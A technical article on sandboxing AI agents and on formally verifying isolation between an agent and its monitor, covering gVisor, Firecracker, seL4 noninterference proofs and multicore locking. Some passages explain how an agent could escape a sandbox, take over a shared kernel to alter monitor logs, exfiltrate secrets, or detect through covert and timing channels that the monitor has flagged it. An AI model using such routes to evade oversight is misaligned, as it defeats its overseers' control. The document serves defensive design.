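# Designing and verifying sandboxes for AI agents

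## What is a sandbox for an AI agent, and what must it keep apart?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run code and act on other systems. A coding agent edits files, installs packages and runs tests, often without anyone reading each command first. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change and contact. Operators use sandboxes because they cannot predict what an agent will run. The model may make a mistake, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection), or act against its operator's intentions for some other reason. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports several real incidents in 2026 in which agents left their sandboxes. In an informal survey in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox.

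The kernel enforces most of the limits in a sandbox. It is the most privileged part of an operating system and controls memory, processors and devices. An ordinary program cannot operate a disk or a network card directly, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or start another program. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart, each with its own kernel. The monitor is software that observes an agent's actions and can record, block or stop them. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. A single exploitable bug in it can let an agent escape, so designers try to keep it small.

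Some writers use "sandbox" more broadly. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) extends the term to robots and supervised field trials, but requires monitoring, a means of intervention and a record of evidence as well as isolation, so a locked-down machine that nobody observes would not qualify. The narrower sense is more common in work on agents, and it has the advantage of treating the boundary and the monitor separately, since either can fail without the other.

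### From a tool call to a running process

Suppose a model outputs a request to run a shell command that downloads a Python package. The output is only text, so a program around the model, called the harness, parses it and carries out the request. Several layers then limit what the command can do. OpenShell, an agent runtime from Nvidia, is a useful example because its parts have distinct jobs, which Abdollahi and colleagues describe.

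1. The harness can apply a check of its own before anything runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission modes that range from full autonomy to user approval of every tool call, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). Approval applies to the request as it stands. It has no hold over what the command does once it is running.
2. The harness starts a process for the command. In OpenShell this process descends from the broker, a small unprivileged program inside the sandbox. Linux passes the restrictions on a process down to all its children, so the new process starts out confined.
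3. The process tries to write a file. The kernel compares the path with a list of permitted paths, using a Linux feature called Landlock, and completes or refuses the write.
4. The process tries to open a network connection. Another Linux feature, seccomp, intercepts the system call, and the broker forwards it to the supervisor, a program outside the sandbox. The supervisor checks the destination against the operator's policy, adds any credential that the request needs, opens the real connection and relays the bytes.
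5. If the process gets round the broker, an outer fence remains: the sandbox has no network path except the channel to its supervisor.

The supervisor is a monitor in the sense above. It holds the policy, but the kernel enforces most of it. The kernel also maintains the page tables, which the processor checks on every memory access. These tables stop one process from reading another's memory. When the agent and the supervisor run on the same kernel, only the page tables protect the supervisor's memory from the agent.

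*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that sandboxing works only if every action goes through the sandbox. In the agent system IronClaw, for example, some tool calls do not. IronClaw runs a tool inside WebAssembly, a restricted language runtime, when the agent calls the tool directly. Calls that go through an MCP server (a separate program that offers tools to agents over a standard protocol) don't get that protection.

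### Where the boundary lies

The designs in common use differ mainly in what untrusted code reaches when it makes a system call.

The lightest design is a **process sandbox**, an ordinary process that gives up most of its rights before it runs anything untrusted. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents one built for developers' workstations. The parent program forks a child process, which installs Landlock rules for files, TCP ports and communication between processes. The child then installs a seccomp filter, which forbids some system calls outright and diverts others to a supervisor in the parent. It waits until the supervisor is attached before loading the untrusted program.

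The kernel enforces rules whose answer is fixed in advance, which adds little overhead. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on a value at run time, such as the address of a connection. A program with two threads could pass the supervisor's check with a permitted address, then replace it before the kernel reads the address again. Sandlock prevents this by copying the address once, checking the copy and making the connection on the program's behalf, so the kernel never rereads the program's version.

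Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds of added start-up time on their own workstation, where a complete run was 44 times faster than with Docker, the most widely used container software. Their threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities, so the sandbox provides no further protection if the agent's code can exploit a bug in a permitted system call.

A container gives its processes a private view of the system. Linux namespaces provide separate process numbers, network interfaces and mount points. Control groups cap memory and processor time, a changed root directory hides the rest of the disk, and seccomp restricts system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon engineers on how they isolate customers' code, describes the seccomp filter as the most important of these security barriers. It reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different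 system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A tight filter therefore breaks software, but loosening it exposes most of the kernel, including its bugs. The right list of allowed calls is very hard to write in advance for an agent that may install any package it finds.

Google's open-source gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary user program but reimplements Linux's system calls, file systems, network stack and process management. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, no system call from the sandbox passes directly to the host.

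The project's gVisor introduction for security researchers follows two calls through the system. When a sandboxed process calls *getpid* to learn its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it without involving the host kernel. When a process reads from a pipe that another sandboxed process is filling, the Sentry may need the host call *futex* to wait. The Sentry makes such host calls itself, from a short list that excludes opening files and creating sockets unless the operator enables particular options. A companion process, the Gofer, opens files and passes them to the Sentry.

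To escape through system calls, an attacker therefore needs one bug in the Sentry and another in the host kernel, which share no code. The developers wrote the Sentry in Go, a memory-safe language, which removes a large class of bugs. They also say that gVisor relies on the host and the hardware to defend against side channels (ways a party unintentionally reveals information to an observer).

Under gVisor, computation and memory access run at native speed. Its *Performance Guide* attributes the overhead to system calls, files and networking. For the healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. Neither slowdown mattered much compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that each call to the model took. Engineers at the Chinese company Ant reported on the gVisor blog (2021) that,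 after tuning, 70% of their applications had under 1% overhead and another 25% had under 3%.

Compatibility is a less obvious problem, since programs cannot use kernel features that the Sentry lacks. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 test cases both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. The pass rate was 86.78% in containers. In gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after repairs, which included adding a missing system call for copying file ranges. Tencent preferred gVisor to virtual-machine sandboxes partly because gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while the paper reports that virtual-machine sandboxes required bare-metal hosts.

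**MicroVMs.** A microVM is a virtual machine with nearly everything optional removed. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda service, gives each workload its own Linux kernel, the guest kernel. The processor's virtualisation hardware confines the guest, and KVM, a part of the host's Linux kernel, manages that hardware. A user program called the virtual machine monitor supplies the virtual devices. (The name is unfortunate. A virtual machine monitor, or VMM, has nothing to do with the monitor that watches an agent.)

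The guest kernel now handles system calls from the agent's process. If a call writes to a file, the guest's file system turns the write into disk blocks, and the guest's driver puts a request to write those blocks into memory it shares with Firecracker, the VMM. Execution then passes to the host, where Firecracker performs the write through an ordinary host system call. The host receives block numbers rather than a file path. Agache and colleagues chose this design because file systems are large and complex, and they wanted to keep the host's file system out of the guest's reach.

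The design treats the guest kernel as hostile. An agent that becomes administrator inside the microVM, or corrupts its kernel, must still get past the VM boundary to reach the host. That boundary exposes much less to attack than a full kernel interface does. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and emulates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, the general-purpose VMM that it replaced, has over 1.4 million lines and more than 40 devices. Firecracker itself also runs inside a process sandbox, the jailer, which permits 24 system calls. But KVM adds another 120,000 lines, and the host's Linux kernel still handles scheduling and memory management. Agache and colleagues concede that relying on Linux enlarges the trusted computing base.

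Firecracker boots a microVM to application code in under 125 milliseconds, adds less than 5 MB of memory per microVM and can create up to 150 microVMs a second on one host. Even 125 milliseconds was too slow for Lambda when a user was waiting, so Amazon keeps one microVM booted in advance for every eight it expects to create per second. Kata Containers also uses lightweight virtual machines, giving each pod (a group of containers) its own kernel in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines.

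| Design | Shared with the host | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, file system, processor | Host kernel, supervisor, agent runtime |
| Container | Kernel, cached files, processor | Host kernel, container software |
| gVisor | Host kernel behind the Sentry, processor | Sentry and host kernel; an escape through system calls needs a bug in each |
| MicroVM | Host scheduling and memory management, processor | Virtualisation hardware, KVM and host kernel; the VMM, with the jailer behind it |

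Speed is a weaker argument for a thin boundary than these start-up times suggest, because an agent's sandbox also has to load software. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose image held three common Python packages and was not yet on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Restoring a saved memory snapshot with one of the packages already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. The hundred milliseconds or so that a microVM needs to boot is therefore seldom most of the user's wait. Boot time matters more when an agent starts a fresh sandbox for every short command.

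### A strong boundary with a bad policy

The strength of a sandbox's boundary is separate from what the operator permits to cross it. Red Hat tested the two separately in July 2026, using three pods with the same coding agent: one in a Kata virtual machine, one under OpenShell on a shared kernel, and one with both. Its engineers ran two attacks against each pod, a command that sent secrets to an outside server and an exploit of a known kernel vulnerability. The virtual machine alone contained the exploit but let the secrets out, because nothing in it inspected outgoing traffic. OpenShell alone blocked the leak, but the exploit compromised the host. Only the pod with both protections withstood both attacks. Red Hat sells one of the two products and tried only two attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how either would perform in general, but it does show that neither protection substitutes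 for the other.

Prasakis draws the same distinction, with a "south boundary" between the sandbox and its host and a "north boundary" between the sandbox and every other machine. A microVM enforces the south boundary, while the north boundary depends on rules. Wang and Zheng point out that a simple rule, such as a list of permitted network addresses, can let an agent reach an attacker's service that shares an address with a legitimate one. Finer rules can inspect the host name, path and method of each web request, but if the traffic is encrypted, the sandboxed software must first accept a certificate that lets the supervisor decrypt it. Even a mathematical proof of noninterference, the property that what one party does makes no difference to what another can observe, makes an exception for permitted flows, so somebody still has to choose those flows well.

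### Three separations on one server

Operators of agents want three separations, and a design can supply one without the others.

A sandbox should separate the agent from the host, so that the agent's code cannot read the host's files or take control of its kernel. Every design above is meant to provide this separation.

A sandbox should also keep agents apart from each other, unless the operator wants them to cooperate. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, put three agents into separate gVisor sandboxes, then connected all three to one chat server and one server that ran their models on shared GPUs. Those agents were meant to communicate, but any service that several agents can write to and read from lets them communicate, whatever its purpose. A kernel boundary between the sandboxes doesn't prevent this.

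A sandbox must also keep the agent apart from the supervisor that monitors it. Abdollahi and colleagues put the supervisor in a second virtual machine. They observe that if the two share a virtual machine, an agent that takes over the machine's kernel can bypass the policy and alter the logs. The sandbox may still protect the host, but the logs are no longer a reliable record of what the agent did.

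For example, a server might have eight processor cores and one accelerator (a processor specialised for AI computation, usually a GPU). A hypervisor runs two virtual machines on it. The agent's machine contains the harness, the tools and every process that the agent starts, and the monitor's machine contains the monitor, its policy and its log. Code in the agent's machine must not be able to change the hypervisor, or to read or change the monitor's memory. If the agent starts subagents in its own machine, they share a guest kernel and the hypervisor does not separate them. A second agent that must be isolated from the first needs a third virtual machine.

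The two machines cannot be completely isolated from each other, because the monitor must receive something from the agent to observe it. They need at least one permitted channel, and the software at the monitor's end must handle whatever the agent sends without being subverted. The trusted computing base therefore includes that software as well as the processor, its firmware and the hypervisor. Both machines also share the server's memory, caches and eight cores, and perhaps an accelerator. Firecracker supported no accelerators at its release, according to AWS's announcement. That avoided the problem of sharing one, but it would not help an operator whose model has to run on this server.

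## What does a proof of isolation say?

When an agent and its monitor run on the same server, the hypervisor must ensure that no program the agent could run can change the monitor's memory. Engineers can test a thousand hostile programs and still miss one that works. Formal verification covers every possible program by stating this requirement mathematically and proving that the hypervisor meets it.

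A verification has three parts. The specification is a statement, in logic, of what the system should do. The model is a mathematical description of what the code does. For a kernel, the model is usually a state machine, which is a set of possible states (the contents of memory and registers) and rules for moving from one to the next. The proof shows that the model satisfies the specification, and a program checks every inference in the proof.

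*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues) reports a proof of isolation for a small general-purpose kernel of the same name. The proof uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people supply the argument and a small core of the tool checks each step. *Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues) uses Z3 for most of the work, an automatic solver that either confirms a condition or produces a counterexample. This saves labour but limits verification to deterministic models with one processor.

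### Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness means that code meets its formal specification for every input. If a system call is specified to add a page of memory to the caller's address space, functionally correct code does exactly that, whatever arguments the caller passes. But the specification itself may be insecure. If it lets any process add any page, a correct kernel will give the agent the monitor's memory on request. In *Above and Beyond*, a talk on the seL4 proofs, Murray and Sewell (2013) ask whether the specification used in the finished functional correctness proof is secure, and the later security proofs answer that question.

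Integrity limits what a party can change. In seL4 a program can refer to a kernel object, such as a thread or a page, only through a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of access rights. The kernel stores the capabilities, and programs cannot forge them. Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved in 2011 that the system's state changes only in ways that the running thread's capabilities authorise. They also proved that, in suitable configurations, no thread's authority grows. An agent that starts without write access to the monitor's log therefore cannot alter the log through any sequence of system calls.

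Confidentiality limits what a party can learn. For example, the monitor may hold a password, or a detection rule that the agent could evade if it knew it. Confidentiality is harder to state than integrity. One can find an integrity violation by comparing the state before and after a step, but each step of a leak may look harmless on its own. Finding the leak requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the secret had been different.

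### From a list of leaks to a definition

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing a file that the owner can read. Others misuse something harmless. Suppose the system refuses to open a file that another program already has open. A program can then signal a 1 by opening the file and a 0 by closing it, while the owner's program tries to open the same file and reads the bit from whether the attempt succeeds. A program can also vary its disk use so that an observer can decode a message from the speed of the machine, or encode a few bits in the bill for the service.

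Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He thought this impractical because it rules out every request to the operating system. The alternative was to block each channel individually, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He used the term "covert channel" for paths that nobody intended for information transfer at all, such as the load on the machine. Later writers also apply the term to misused storage, so it now means any path by which two cooperating parties pass information through something not meant for communication.

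*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, which constrains what an observer sees regardless of the path the information might take, so there is no need to list the possible paths.

Take an observer $B$. Write $s \sim_B t$ when the states $s$ and $t$ look the same to $B$, meaning that everything $B$ may observe has the same value in both. The rest of the state, including the other party's secrets, may differ. Let $s_n$ and $t_n$ be the states that the system reaches $n$ steps after $s$ and $t$. If $B$ is to learn nothing about the secrets, then for every $n$ and every pair of reachable states,

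$$s \sim_B t \;\Rightarrow\; s_n \sim_B t_n.$$

In other words, if the system runs twice from starting points that differ only in the other party's secrets, $B$'s view must be the same in both runs. This condition excludes leaks through files, locks or bills without naming these channels, provided that the model includes them.

Von Oheimb, in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, introduced a condition of this kind under the name nonleakage. Goguen and Meseguer's original compares a run that contains the other party's actions with a run that omits them. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes it as

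$$\mathrm{output}(\mathrm{run}(s_0,\alpha),a)=\mathrm{output}(\mathrm{run}(s_0,\mathrm{purge}(\alpha,B)),a).$$

Here $\alpha$ is any sequence of actions from the initial state $s_0$, and $a$ is an action that $B$ performs afterwards to observe the output. The function purge deletes from $\alpha$ every action by a party that is not allowed to influence $B$. This version is stricter in one respect, because it also hides from $B$ whether the other party did anything.

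### Two partitions and a shared counter

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues illustrate the definition with a kernel that numbers new threads in sequence. Their example adapts easily to an agent and a monitor that the kernel keeps in separate partitions (isolated parts of the system).

Suppose the kernel numbers all new processes from one counter, which stands at 3. The secret is whether the monitor has flagged the agent as suspicious. If it has, the monitor starts an extra process to save evidence. The agent starts one process before the monitor's turn and one after.

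| Turn | Agent not flagged | Agent flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts a process | Agent receives 3 | Agent receives 3 |
| Monitor's turn | Monitor starts nothing | Monitor starts process 4 |
| Agent starts a process | Agent receives 4 | Agent receives 5 |

The runs differ at the start only in the monitor's secret, but the agent's second number differs too, so noninterference fails. Without reading any of the monitor's memory, the agent has learned that the monitor flagged it.

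Nobody can check every run of a real kernel in this way. Rushby gives an unwinding theorem, a version of an earlier one by Goguen and Meseguer, which reduces the claim about whole runs to conditions on single steps. Each condition is a proof obligation, a statement the verifier must prove to establish the claim about whole runs. The verifier first chooses the agent's view, the parts of the state that count as visible to the agent. The verifier must then prove three obligations to show complete isolation.

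1. If two states look the same to the agent, any action by the agent returns the same result in both (output consistency).
2. An action by the monitor leaves the agent's view unchanged (local respect).
3. If two states look the same to the agent, they still look the same after the same action in each (step consistency).

The agent cannot read the counter directly, so the verifier might first leave it out of the agent's view. Output consistency then fails, because states with the counter at 4 and at 5 look the same, but starting a process returns 4 in one and 5 in the other. Adding the counter to the view restores output consistency but violates local respect, because the monitor changes the counter when it starts a process. No view can satisfy all three obligations, because the theorem would then imply that the system is secure, and the table shows that it is not.

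The fix is to give each partition its own counter and to identify each process by its partition and number. The agent's view then includes the agent's counter but not the monitor's.

- The number that the agent receives depends only on the agent's counter, so output consistency holds.
- The monitor's turn changes only the monitor's counter, so local respect holds.
- If the agent's counter is equal in two states and the agent starts a process in both, the counter rises by one in both. If the monitor acts, it stays as it was. Step consistency holds.

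No single step can make the two runs look different to the agent, so by induction, no sequence of steps can either. The agent now receives 3 and then 4, regardless of the monitor's decision.

Many kernel services contain something like this counter. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues describe a pool of memory pages in which one thread signals a bit by taking the last page or leaving it, and another reads the bit by trying to allocate a page. Giving each partition its own quota closes that channel. Error messages can also leak information, for instance when a call returns one error for a free page and a different one for a page that belongs to another partition.

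Noninterference is strict enough to reject some designs that work well in practice. For example, several systems encrypt their sequential process numbers before handing them out. With 64-bit identifiers the leak is negligible, but the output still depends on another party's behaviour, so the design violates the definition.

### Flows that must pass through an intermediary

The definition easily accommodates the one-way flow that a monitor needs. The policy allows information to flow from agent to monitor, so the monitor's view may depend on what the agent does. A rule such as "the agent may reach the network, but only through a filter" is harder to express.

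*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes this problem in a device that encrypts network traffic. One component, called red, receives readable messages. Another, called black, sends packets onto the network. Message bodies must pass from red to black through an encryption unit. Packet headers have to stay readable, so they take a bypass, where a small program called a censor checks that they look like legitimate headers. Red and black must communicate, but the device is secure only if the encryption unit and the bypass are the only channels between them.

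The security kernels of the time enforced one policy across the whole system, so their designers had to exempt "trusted processes" from it. A printer spooler, for example, ran at the highest classification so that it could read everybody's files, but the policy forbade it to delete a less secret file after printing it. Rushby proposed designing such a system as if each component ran on its own machine, with wires only between components that are allowed to communicate. A separation kernel reproduces that arrangement on one processor, so that no component can distinguish this from running on separate machines. The kernel enforces only the separation and the permitted connections.

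His example, a British kernel called SUE, occupied about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11/34. It gave each component a fixed region of memory. Its designers excluded direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor, because DMA would have bypassed the memory protection on that machine.

To prove separation, Rushby mapped each state of the shared machine to a state of an imaginary private machine for each component. When a component acts, its private machine must change exactly as it would if the component were alone, and it must not change when another component acts. Four further conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. Meeting all six conditions proves complete isolation, but the encryption device needs wires between its components, so Rushby suggested cutting them in the proof. The verifier replaces each object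 that two components share with two separate objects, one for each end, and tries to prove that the components are now isolated. If the proof succeeds, the shared objects were the only channels between the components.

A noninterference policy should be able to describe such a system. Write $\rightsquigarrow$ for "may influence". The device's policy permits red $\rightsquigarrow$ bypass and bypass $\rightsquigarrow$ black, and the same two steps through the encryption unit, but not red $\rightsquigarrow$ black. Such a policy is intransitive, because permitting both steps does not permit the direct flow. Rushby explained in 1992 that the original definition of noninterference cannot express this policy. If the policy omits red $\rightsquigarrow$ black, the definition forbids anything red does from affecting black, even though all of black's data comes from red. If the policy includes it, red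 could send data to black directly and avoid the encryption.

Intransitive noninterference changes which actions the comparison deletes. Rushby adopted a definition by Haigh and Young in which whether an action is deleted depends on the actions that follow it. If red acts and black then observes the result with nothing in between, the comparison deletes red's action, and black's observation must stay the same. If the bypass acts after red and before black observes, the comparison keeps red's action, because the bypass may have passed its effect on to black.

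The same form of policy can allow declassification, the deliberate release of information that would otherwise stay confidential. For example, a filter could remove passwords from an agent's web request and send the rest. The theorem guarantees that the request can reach the network only through the filter. It does not guarantee that the filter removes the right things, which Rushby leaves to a specification of the filter.

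### The seL4 theorem on one core

Murray and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind about the 8,830 lines of C that implement seL4. Earlier proofs of information flow covered hand-written models of kernels. The closest of these, for the commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B, relied on a careful informal argument to connect its model to the code, so a programming error could invalidate the result.

The seL4 proof begins with an abstract specification, 4,970 lines of Isabelle/HOL that describe the effect of each system call but not how the code achieves it. Gerwin Klein and colleagues had shown in 2009 that the C code refines this specification. One state machine refines another if, from the same starting state and for the same sequence of transitions, the second can reach every observable state that the first can. The code may therefore have fewer possible behaviours than the specification allows,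 but none outside it.

Refinement lets the verifiers prove a property of the simple specification and conclude that it holds for the code, but ordinary refinement does not preserve noninterference. Suppose a specification allows an allocation to return any free page. A program that returns page 8 when the monitor has flagged the agent, and page 9 otherwise, satisfies that specification but leaks whether the agent has been flagged.

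Murray and colleagues therefore used a version of noninterference that forbids unspecified choices visible to user programs. They had to write some of the kernel's hidden choices into the specification and repair the earlier proofs. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues list two other remedies. The caller can choose the physical page, or the interface can refer to memory by virtual addresses and never expose the physical page.

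The theorem is a form of nonleakage. If two reachable states agree on the scheduler's private data and on the contents of every partition that the policy allows to influence partition $p$ during the next $n$ steps, then the contents of $p$ are identical after $n$ steps from each state. This is true for any $p$ and any $n$. It holds even if the attacker knows the code and configuration of the entire system, and all the user programs are malicious and working together.

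One step in this theorem covers everything a partition does between two timer ticks. The verifiers chose such large steps because the number of times a long system call checks for interrupts can depend on secret data. Other partitions cannot observe anything about this number until they next run, and by then the timer has reached the same point regardless of the number.

The proof again goes step by step. If the policy does not let the running partition influence $p$, the integrity theorem already shows that $p$ stays unchanged, so much of the work on integrity also helps prove confidentiality. If the policy does allow the influence, the verifiers must show that the change in $p$ depends only on data that the policy allows to flow there. Notifications between partitions were among the hardest cases. When a partition sends one, the kernel checks the state of the receiving end, but the sender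 must get the same result whether or not a receiver is waiting.

A small example in the paper would suit a monitor that only observes. Partition 1 can send notifications to partition 2, and partition 2 can read one page of partition 1's memory. The theorem implies that information can flow from 1 to 2 but never back. If the agent is in partition 1 and the monitor is in partition 2, the monitor can read what the agent writes to that page without revealing anything to the agent. A monitor that also blocks actions needs a permitted flow in the other direction, because the agent can tell when its request is refused.

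### What the theorem requires

The first program starts with complete authority. It creates the partitions, hands out capabilities and then destroys itself. The theorem applies from that point on, and only if the program has set up a suitable configuration.

The scheduler gives each partition a fixed time slice in a fixed order. It can influence every partition, so if any partition could influence it, secrets could pass through the scheduler from that partition to any other. The security proof required only two changes to the C code, which were adding this scheduler and making one small simplification. Every partition may have access to the schedule, which reveals that the other partitions exist.

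The system must also disable all interrupts except the timer's, because seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Device drivers then have to check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for a signal.

A subtler restriction, on deleting capabilities, surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it is deleted. The effect of a deletion in one partition therefore depends on whether another partition still holds a capability to the same object, so deletion is a covert channel. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a place no partition can reach. No partition can then delete the last copy, so communication channels between partitions become permanent.

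These rules suit a system with a fixed set of components. Inside a partition, programs can still create and destroy threads and allocate memory, and a modified Linux can run there with its applications. But the theorem does not cover a platform that creates a new isolated partition for each task an agent receives.

Besides the configuration, the original theorem relied on several unproved assumptions. Murray and Sewell reported in 2013 that a further proof had removed one of them, the correctness of the compiler. The new proof uses a formal description of the ARM instruction set, developed at Cambridge, to show that the compiled binary behaves as the C code specifies. The security theorems therefore hold for the machine code that the processor runs. If a compiler error changed the kernel's behaviour, the new proof would fail.

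| Assumption of the original theorem | How it could fail | Position in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Correct C becomes incorrect machine code | Removed by the proof down to the binary |
| 450 lines of assembly code | A cache operation is in the wrong place | Assumed |
| Boot code | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not allow | Assumed; an earlier version had a proof at the design level |
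| Hardware | The processor departs from its formal model | Assumed |
| No DMA | A device overwrites memory that belongs to another partition | Assumed |
| Correct configuration | A partition receives a capability that it should not have | Assumed; Murray and colleagues considered it provable |

The ban on DMA is the most awkward of these for a server that runs AI models, because accelerators and fast network cards use DMA to move data. Murray and colleagues suggested that they might one day be able to relax the ban by using an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach by DMA.

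### What a true theorem can leave out

Murray and colleagues note that attackers have broken many systems with published security proofs. They trace such failures to invalid reasoning, unrealistic assumptions, or a property that does not mean what people thought it meant. A proof checker makes invalid reasoning very unlikely, but it does not help when people misunderstand the property, because a theorem can be true and still describe the wrong property.

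Researchers have repeatedly found errors in the theory of noninterference itself. Rushby reported in 1992 that Goguen and Meseguer's first method for policies like that of the encryption device was incorrect, and that others had found a subtle flaw in his own proposal to cut the wires. Van der Meyden later argued that Haigh and Young's definition, which Rushby had adopted in their place, also permits flows it was meant to exclude. He objects to the definition itself, so checking a kernel's code against it would not have revealed the problem.

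An operator can make a simpler mistake of the same kind by writing a policy that permits the leak. In the counter example, adding "the monitor may influence the agent" to the policy would make the original system pass unchanged. The theorem would be true, but the agent would still learn whether the monitor had flagged it. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues therefore treat the policy as part of what users must trust, and keep it to a few lines of Python so that people can read it.

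A model can also omit part of the mechanism it is supposed to secure. Rushby's example is the Bell–La Padula model, an influential set of access rules for military systems. When Bell and La Padula applied it to the Multics operating system, they did not treat the table of access rights as an object that could itself carry information. Two of the operations they specified for changing access rights allowed insecure flows, although the model prevented such flows through every object it recognised.

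The model of the hardware can be wrong too. When seL4 switches partitions, it must leave nothing from the old partition in the processor's registers, and Murray and colleagues proved this for the registers in their model. They describe a careless port of the kernel to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could leave a message there for the next. The proof might still succeed, because the model doesn't include those registers. Finding the channel would require comparing the model with the actual processor.

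The proof's largest omission is timing. The seL4 model has timer ticks but no durations, so it cannot represent how long an operation takes. A partition can delay the start of the next one by making a system call just before its slice ends, and the next partition can measure that delay. Shared caches create similar timing channels. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these channels exist in seL4 and that their proof does not address them.

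The theorem also assumes a single processor core. Each step belongs to one partition, and the kernel finishes handling one request before it starts another, except at points where the model allows an interruption. On a server with eight cores, the agent and the monitor could make system calls at the same time. The kernel could then pass through intermediate states that do not occur in the single-core model, so the proof does not cover them.

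## How does a single lock make a multicore kernel easier to verify?

When two cores run kernel code at the same time, even a simple operation can go wrong. Suppose a kernel counts how many processes can use a page of memory, so that it can reuse the page when the count falls to 0. To add a process, it reads the count into a register, adds 1 and writes the result back. *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels* (McLeod, 2022) uses the same three instructions to show how two cores can interfere. The count starts at 0, and each core adds one process.

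| Step | Core 1 | Core 2 | Count in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Writes 1 | | 1 |
| 4 | | Writes 1 | 1 |

Two processes can now use the page, but the count is 1, an error called a lost update. When one process releases the page, the count falls to 0, and the kernel may give the page to the monitor. If the other process belongs to the agent, the agent can then write to the monitor's memory.

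The same code is correct on one core. A sequential proof assumes that the count stays the same between the read and the write, but a second core can change it in that gap. Two cores running three instructions each can interleave them in 20 orders, and only 2 give the right count. With a hundred instructions each, there are about $10^{59}$ orders, too many to check one at a time.

On most modern processors, a core may also run instructions out of order when they appear independent, which is called weak memory ordering. In McLeod's second example, two variables A and B start at 0. Core 1 writes 1 to A and then reads B, while core 2 writes 1 to B and then reads A. If each core ran its instructions in order, at least one would read 1, but under weak memory ordering both can read 0. Programmers control this with barriers, instructions that force earlier memory accesses to finish before later ones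 begin.

### Users and kernels running at the same time

Corey Lewis works at Proofcraft, a company that maintains and extends seL4's proofs. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of concurrency on a multicore machine, each of which affects a proof differently.

User programs can run at the same time. For example, the agent may write a message to a shared page while the monitor is reading that page, so the monitor sees half of the old message and half of the new one. Lewis treats this as part of the system's overall design, outside the kernel's verification. A proof about the whole system would still have to cover it.

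A user program can also run on one core while the kernel runs on another. On a single core, a program that makes a system call stops until the kernel returns. On several cores, another thread of the same program can keep running and change memory that the kernel is reading. For example, it could replace a value after the kernel has checked it. Sandlock's supervisor prevents the same trick by copying network addresses. The verifiers must prove that the kernel never depends on data that a user program can change in this way.

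Finally, the kernel can run on two cores at once, which is how the lost update happens. A designer can use locks to make the cores take turns, or give each core its own kernel and data.

### From kernel entry to release

A big lock is a single lock that lets only one core at a time run kernel code. Elphinstone, Zarrabi and colleagues (2016), in *An Evaluation of Coarse-Grained Locking for Multicore Microkernels*, describe how they added one to seL4.

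1. Core 3 enters the kernel's privileged mode and runs the entry code, which saves the program's registers on a kernel stack reserved for that core. It does not hold the lock yet.
2. Core 3 requests the lock. If another core holds it, core 3 joins a queue and waits.
3. Once core 3 has the lock, the kernel checks everything that the call requires, then carries out the call in a second phase that cannot fail. Interrupts stay disabled, although long operations pause at set points to check for them.
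4. Core 3 releases the lock.
5. Core 3 finishes any hardware work that affects only itself, such as loading another program's page table. The exit code then restores the registers of the next program and starts it.

Programs on the other cores run throughout, and wait only if they need the kernel too.

Colvin, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore Architectures*, express the benefit as two conditions. Let $x$ be a variable that the lock protects, and $x'$ its value after one step. Core $i$ relies on every step by another core to satisfy

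$$\mathit{lock} = \mathrm{held}(i) \;\Rightarrow\; x' = x.$$

In other words, nobody else changes $x$ while core $i$ holds the lock. In return, core $i$ guarantees that its own steps satisfy

$$\mathit{lock} \neq \mathrm{held}(i) \;\Rightarrow\; x' = x,$$

so it never changes $x$ without the lock. If every core keeps its guarantee, every core can rely on the others. The verifiers can then check the code for each core separately and never have to list the possible orders.

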